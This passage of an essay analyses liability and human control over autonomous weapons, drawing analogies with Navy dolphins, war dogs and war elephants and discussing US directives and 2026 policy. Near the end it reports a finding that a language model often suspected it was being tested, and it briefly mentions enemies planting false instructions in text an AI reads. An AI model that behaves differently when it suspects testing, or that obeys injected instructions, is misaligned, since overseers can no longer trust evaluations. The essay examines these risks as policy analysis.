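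The dolphins are better support for Darling's preventive measures. Each animal has assigned handlers, so if one rams the wrong diver, the Navy can find out who trained it and who sent it out. Assigning handlers is good administrative practice, and a navy could do the same for drones, but it isn't a legal precedent.

### The objection from design

Drones, unlike dolphins, have designers. *Why robots should not be treated like animals* (Johnson and Verdicchio, 2018) argues that comparisons with animals are misleading when it comes to legal liability. According to a University of Bergen summary, Johnson and Verdicchio accept that people can train both animals and robots and that both can cause harm, but they consider it fundamental that animals are living things that suffer and robots are machines.

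Who should pay for a boat damaged by a robot depends far more on the robot being a manufactured product than on whether it can suffer. A trainer has to work with a dolphin's basic temperament, for which nobody is responsible. Engineers, however, choose a drone's sensors, set the confidence threshold for reporting a mine, and test the drone before the Navy buys it. If they set that threshold badly, a court can ask them to explain why.

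In *The best books of 2021*, Ings (2021) credits Darling with reminding us that people design robots and could use them to exploit our better nature. According to Venkatraman's New Scientist review of *The New Breed*, Darling thinks it could be easier to assign blame for what robots do because people create and train them.

She concedes other differences. Animals can feel, but she thinks a robot suffers no more than a kitchen blender. She can train a dog to fetch but not to vacuum, yet she thinks animals handle unexpected situations better than any machine. She told Wired that robots, unlike animals, can pass on your secrets. InsideHook quotes her as writing that she isn't suggesting "that we treat robots exactly like animals under the law".

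These concessions answer the objection, but they make the analogy less useful. If blame is easier to assign because robots have makers, ordinary product liability is a better starting point than the law of oxen. The comparison with animals still helps to correct people who want to blame the machine, but it helps much less in dividing responsibility among a designer, a manufacturer, an owner and an operator, because an ox usually had one owner and no manufacturer.

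Darling told Science Friday that we may end up blaming the driver of a self-driving car, who was supposed to watch the road constantly while the car did 99% of the work. A sailor who supervises a drone could be in the same position if keeping people responsible means blaming whoever is nearest.

### The responsibility gap

Even when there is a manufacturer to sue, it may seem unfair to hold anyone responsible for some harms. Asaro traces this problem to two features of autonomous systems. First, they can be unpredictable, especially if they keep learning after the sale from data that neither the maker nor the user controls, and product liability depends heavily on what the maker could have foreseen. Second, the systems act without being legal persons, so no one can sue or punish them. Asaro thinks unpredictability alone would be manageable if the law could hold the people who introduced it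 liable.

His comparison with employees shows why the second feature matters. An employer usually pays for damage that a driver causes while making deliveries. If the driver takes the truck to visit a friend, the driver is liable instead. Tacoma, the dolphin who went missing at Umm Qasr, made a similar detour, but no court could have held him liable. If the keeper of an animal or a robot is liable only for its assigned work, nobody is liable for damage it causes on a detour.

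Schaerer, Kelley and Nicolescu proposed in 2009, well before Darling's book, that the law of animals could help assign liability for robots. As Asaro describes the approach, the law might treat some advanced AI systems like wild animals, with strict liability, and others like domesticated ones, with ordinary property liability. This is more definite than Darling's argument, because a court could use it to decide which rule to apply, while she offers a range of regulatory tools and no formula for who pays.

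Asaro doubts that anyone could sort the systems reliably. A regulator would have to determine that an AI system is "domesticated" and that it stays that way. People know roughly what to expect from dogs after living with them for thousands of years, but an AI system that keeps learning could become dangerous without its owner noticing. The breadth of current AI makes this concern more serious than it was in 2016.

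He also worries that strict liability would expose companies to large and uncertain risks and slow the adoption of beneficial AI. This concern is reasonable for medical robots but less persuasive for weapons, because governments can afford to pay and slower adoption might be good.

Strict liability can make someone pay for harm, but it can't establish who is to blame. A tiger's keeper may have to pay for an attack even if he did nothing wrong. Money may be enough when a drone wrecks a fishing boat, but if it kills the fisherman, his family will probably also want to know who decided to send it and what that person knew about the risk.

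## Trained animals as a model for controlling autonomous weapons

US policy distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by whether a human operator chooses the target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets without further human action once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous system is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and rank possible targets and time the shot, as long as the operator decides which ones to attack.

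The operator has to select a particular group, such as one flotilla of enemy ships. "Enemy warships" is too broad because it describes a type of target. A weapon that attacks anything of a given type is therefore autonomous, even if a person chose the search area and can call off the attack.

With either kind of weapon, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. Developers have to test the weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and give trained operators clear ways to switch its functions on and off. If the weapon can't finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it has to stop or ask for further input. An autonomous weapon that targets people also needs approval from three senior officials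 before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive this review when the military need is urgent.

The vagueness is partly deliberate. In Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Noah Tan reports that US diplomats defended it in 2016, arguing that the right level of judgment varies with the setting. Others prefer "meaningful human control", which requires that people know enough about a weapon's use of force, and have enough influence over it, to be held responsible for it. Tan considers that term equally ambiguous.

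### The rules in 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered a revision of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon until September 3 to issue an update and required a review every year after that. As of early December there was no public sign of a new version, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to US policy.

Congress has also enacted a provision on notification when officials waive the directive's requirements, covered in *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws. Senator Mark Kelly has since added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

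UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Russia blocked formal negotiations, and the 128 countries involved will keep talking until 2028, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States and Russia weakened the agreement, leaving open whether future rules will be binding.

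### Where the Navy's animals would fall

The Pentagon wrote the directive for machines, and it excludes unarmed platforms and systems that aren't weapons, so a dolphin that only marks mines would fall outside it. But suppose the Navy gave the dolphin an explosive charge to place on mines. If its handlers considered each find and then sent the dolphin back with a charge for that object, the arrangement would be semi-autonomous. If the dolphin carried the charge from the start and placed it on anything it took for a mine, it would judge the echo the same way, but the arrangement would be autonomous because its handlers would have chosen only a type of target.

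The sea lions that cuff swimmers are harder to classify, because the directive also covers non-lethal force. The handler authorizes each use of the cuff, so the practice looks semi-autonomous. A machine that found and restrained swimmers without human authorization would need the senior officials' approval.

### The marine mammal system as a team

*Analogies in War* (Duck of Minerva, November 7, 2016) makes the fullest case for using the Navy's animals as a model. The attached biography suggests that the author is Heather Roff, who researches military AI. The essay followed a meeting of governments, companies and academics where the author felt that policy makers lacked a good analogy for how people can control an autonomous system.

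A military dog usually works near its handler, but a dolphin works out of sight, adapts to changing conditions without direction and still carries out the task its handler gave it. Supporters of autonomous weapons likewise want a weapon that follows the commander's intent, copes with surprises and operates without communications, while people make the important decisions.

The author sees the main difficulty in the gap between two decisions. A commander weighs the likely harm to civilians before deciding to send a weapon, and the weapon later decides whether to attack what it has found. If conditions have changed in the meantime, the second decision can make the first irrelevant.

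The proposed solution treats the animal, trainer and equipment as one team. Each has its own tasks, and the human's job is to make sure the training, certification and assignments are right. The trainer also needs certification and supervision, so a failure can have several causes and is unlikely to be the animal's fault alone. For this reason, the author told several governments that the marine mammal system is an example of meaningful human control.

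A weapon that learns therefore can't just be stored in a warehouse like an artillery shell. It needs continual training with the people who use it, and a one-time legal review designed for munitions that never change won't be enough. The essay also concludes that such weapons would need limits on time, distance and area.

The essay supports the point about training with *Florida v. Harris*, in which the US Supreme Court held that a police dog's certification and continued training can make its sniff reliable enough to justify a search. The case is good evidence that institutions can learn to trust an animal's report. But the dog's alert only allows the police to search, and if the dog is wrong, they find nothing. An autonomous weapon acts on its own report, so a level of reliability that is adequate for a search could be far too low for an attack.

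Like the police dog, the Navy's dolphins have the advantage that people check their reports before anyone uses force. This check provides much of the control that the essay attributes to teamwork. Without it, a navy could still train and certify everyone involved, but nobody would check the choice of target.

 Without it, a navy could still train and certify everyone involved, but nobody would be checking the choice of target.

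### Crootof's objection

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argues in Just Security's *Weapon, Combatant, Child, Animal* that every available analogy for autonomous weapons is misleading. Calling these systems weapons understates their independence, while comparing them to soldiers, child soldiers or animals overstates it. She developed the argument at length in a 2018 paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy*.

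Crootof's objection matters because the choice of analogy can settle a legal question before anyone has argued it. The law of war requires fighters to distinguish soldiers from civilians. If an autonomous system is a weapon, it can be lawful as long as people use it where it will hit only lawful targets. If it is a combatant, it must make the distinction itself, which she thought such systems couldn't reliably do. She observes that both supporters and opponents of a ban switch between the two analogies as it suits them.

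Like autonomous weapons, child soldiers can act independently and aren't liable for war crimes, but the ban on using them exists to protect children, and weapons need no such protection. Crootof thinks animals that fight may be the best comparison. Training can change their behavior, but nobody can teach them the law of war or hold them responsible for breaking it. There is little written law on animal combatants to borrow, so she calls for a new treaty on "unconventional warfighters". Ten years later, governments have not even agreed to begin formal negotiations on autonomous weapons.

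The lack of law on animal combatants barely weakens the Duck of Minerva essay's argument, because the essay draws on the Navy's working practices. A navy can certify a drone and its operator together whether or not such a law exists.

Crootof's point about physical form is harder to answer, because an autonomous weapon might be a swarm, a computer virus or a network whose sensors, software and missiles are in different places. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* now argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a separate weapon system. A defender of the essay could call the whole network a team and certify everyone in it, but we can learn little about how to do that from a dolphin and its handler. The analogy works best for a single machine with an assigned operator, such as an underwater drone. Crootof accepted in 2016 that most physical systems then in use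 were constrained enough to regulate like other weapons.

### Animals that carried weapons

The Navy's animals are an easy test of the model because the Navy says they don't carry weapons. A harder test comes from World War II, when the Soviet army trained dogs to carry explosives under enemy tanks. According to popular histories, the dogs had learned to find food under Soviet tanks, and in battle some ran back toward their own side with the charge still attached. How often this happened is uncertain.

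Once the handler released the dog, it didn't return to report a target, so the handler had no later chance to call off the attack. A Navy handler can still do so by withholding the cuff. The dog's handler might have aimed it at a particular group of tanks, but the dog had learned only to go under tanks, not to tell that group from others. Some homing missiles have the same limitation, and the Pentagon still classes them as semi-autonomous if operators use tactics that make it likely that only the selected targets will be in the missile's view.

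*War Elephants* (Feldman, Dant and Dreany, 2024) draws lessons for AI weapons from the longer record of elephants in war. When Antigonus Gonatas besieged Megara in 266 BC, the defenders covered pigs in tar, set them alight and drove them at his elephants, which panicked and broke the siege. Afterwards he housed pigs with his elephants to get the elephants used to them. This was sensible, but it prepared them only for a threat they had already faced.

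In 1023, saboteurs drugged the water of Mahmud of Ghazni's elephants, and the animals rampaged through his camp. Mahmud ordered them killed, but their mahouts, the people who drove and cared for them, regained enough control to lead them into the forest to recover. The mahouts could do this because they knew the animals and could reach them. A drone operator may have neither advantage, especially if an enemy jams the radio link.

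Feldman and colleagues also credit King Pyrrhus with separating the mahout's job from that of the soldiers who fought from the elephant's back. They propose a similar division for AI weapons, in which soldiers would supervise the weapons while separate operators monitored the AI models and, if one was failing, replaced it or switched to fixed rules. This is a useful addition to the Navy's model because a person busy with a battle would have trouble noticing that the software is behaving oddly.

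Their plan for lost communications is less convincing. An AI "proxy" that had learned from the human operators would supervise the weapon, and a rule-based failsafe could withdraw it. The proxy would have to supervise alone in exactly the unfamiliar situations where the operators' past decisions are a poor guide. The failsafe is the better part of the plan, because it can withdraw the weapon without identifying what has gone wrong.

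In The Strategy Bridge's *Autonomous Weapons*, naval officer Matthew Hipple argues that a war dog already meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon and that armies have used war dogs for 2,600 years. He thinks machines should worry us less than dogs because engineers determine a machine's software, failsafes and purpose, while a dog's training is imperfect, unique to that dog and liable to give way to instinct.

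The long history of war dogs shows that armies accepted them, but not that the dogs spared bystanders. Hipple's claim about control also fits older software better than current AI. Engineers write the rules of a simple homing weapon, but a system that learns from data acquires behavior that nobody wrote down, and in that respect it is more like a dog than he allows.

### What changes when the agent is a machine

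The Navy has to train and assess each dolphin separately, over years. Because software is easy to copy, a military can test one AI system thoroughly, install it in thousands of weapons and correct them all with one update, but any fault in the system will also be in every weapon.

Suppose 1,000 drones each have a 1% chance of attacking a wrong target on any given day. If their errors are independent, there will be about 10 wrong attacks a day, and commanders will soon notice the problem. Now suppose the drones share a fault that makes them all attack a wrong target in certain weather, which occurs on one day in a hundred. The long-run average is still 10 wrong attacks a day, but months may pass without an error before 1,000 happen at once. Feldman and colleagues recommend using several different models for this reason, and because an enemy who fools one copy can fool them all. However, each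 additional model needs its own tests, and the Pentagon wants to build drones quickly and in large numbers. It plans to have an Autonomous Warfare Command with that mission in initial operation by October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

A machine's speed mostly makes it harder to control. A dolphin has to swim back to the boat to report, which gives its handler time to think. A machine can find and attack a target before its operator has understood the display, which makes the right to override it nearly useless. A military could build in a delay by having the machine report instantly over a working radio link and then wait for an answer, but it will be reluctant to do so if the enemy's weapons attack without waiting for approval.

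Machines are easier to inspect and modify than animals. Handlers can't see how sure a dolphin is, but a drone can record its sensor data and its confidence in each target. These records don't necessarily explain why the drone acted as it did. Under the directive, developers have to show that they can reprogram a weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. Fixing one fault may cause another, so the directive also calls for new tests to confirm that safety features still work.

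An AI system that understands language can follow orders that no trainer could teach a dolphin, such as "wait if a fishing boat comes within a kilometer". It can also ask what an unclear order means. These abilities make the system easier to control, but they also give it more room to misread an order or apply it in a way its commander never intended. A dolphin has much less to misunderstand because it knows only a few signals. An enemy might also plant false instructions in the text or radio traffic the AI system reads.

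Enemy interference is a greater problem overall for machines than for animals. Someone who wants to drug or frighten an animal usually has to get near it, while a hacker could reach a whole fleet of drones from another country. Encryption and software repairs help, but jamming is harder to deal with. A drone that needs its operator's approval becomes useless when it loses contact, which gives militaries a reason to let drones choose targets alone. Tan reports that Russia's V2U drone, which Ukrainian intelligence called autonomous, can operate where radio control is impossible.

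The last difference is that an AI system may be able to recognize a test. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that one leading language model very often considered that it might be in a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. The model wasn't a weapon, and the finding doesn't show that it would have behaved worse in real use. But if a system behaves more carefully when it suspects a test, good test results will overstate its safety. Trained animals also perform differently in a pen and at sea, which is why the Deep Ops trainers moved their whales to open water in stages. Realistic rehearsal may not be enough for a system that can recognize a test, and the military would also have to monitor it closely in actual use.

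### Who answers for harm

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to enemy movement in one place, so he authorized them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision had been his. Human judgment doesn't prevent such mistakes, but in this case everyone knew who was responsible.

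Ramos thinks autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered settings such as the open ocean, but not in close ground combat. The Navy's animal program gives some reason for caution even at sea, because the animals often work in harbors, where a swimmer may be a civilian or a friendly diver.

The operator of an autonomous weapon is the easiest person to blame for the harm it causes, but may be the least able to prevent it. Holding operators responsible is fair if they ignored a warning or used the weapon outside its approved limits, but much less fair if they had two seconds to stop an attack and no reason to doubt the display.

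Commanders bear more responsibility, because they decide where to send the weapon, for how long and against what. The doctrine of command responsibility makes them liable for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. The doctrine fits machines badly, since a machine can't commit a crime. A commander's own decision is a better basis for responsibility, but even that can be hard to connect to the harm. Tan imagines a brigade that launches a swarm at a formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the formation has scattered, and the swarm hunts for individual tanks in the area. If its attack then violates the law of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible.

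Developers should answer for faults they could have found, as the objection from design suggests. But their control over a weapon may end at delivery. In early 2026 Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon took coercive action against the company, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NSPM-11 later required agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. There are good military reasons for this rule, but a government that removes a developer's power to stop a weapon also becomes more responsible for how people use it.

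A state is responsible under international law for violations by its armed forces. Since compensation alone doesn't show who made the mistake, the state should also have to record who approved the target, what limits they set and which software version the weapon was running. The Navy can usually trace a dolphin's mission to the people who trained the animal and sent it out, and a military that can't do the same for an autonomous weapon has less control over that weapon than the Navy has over a dolphin.
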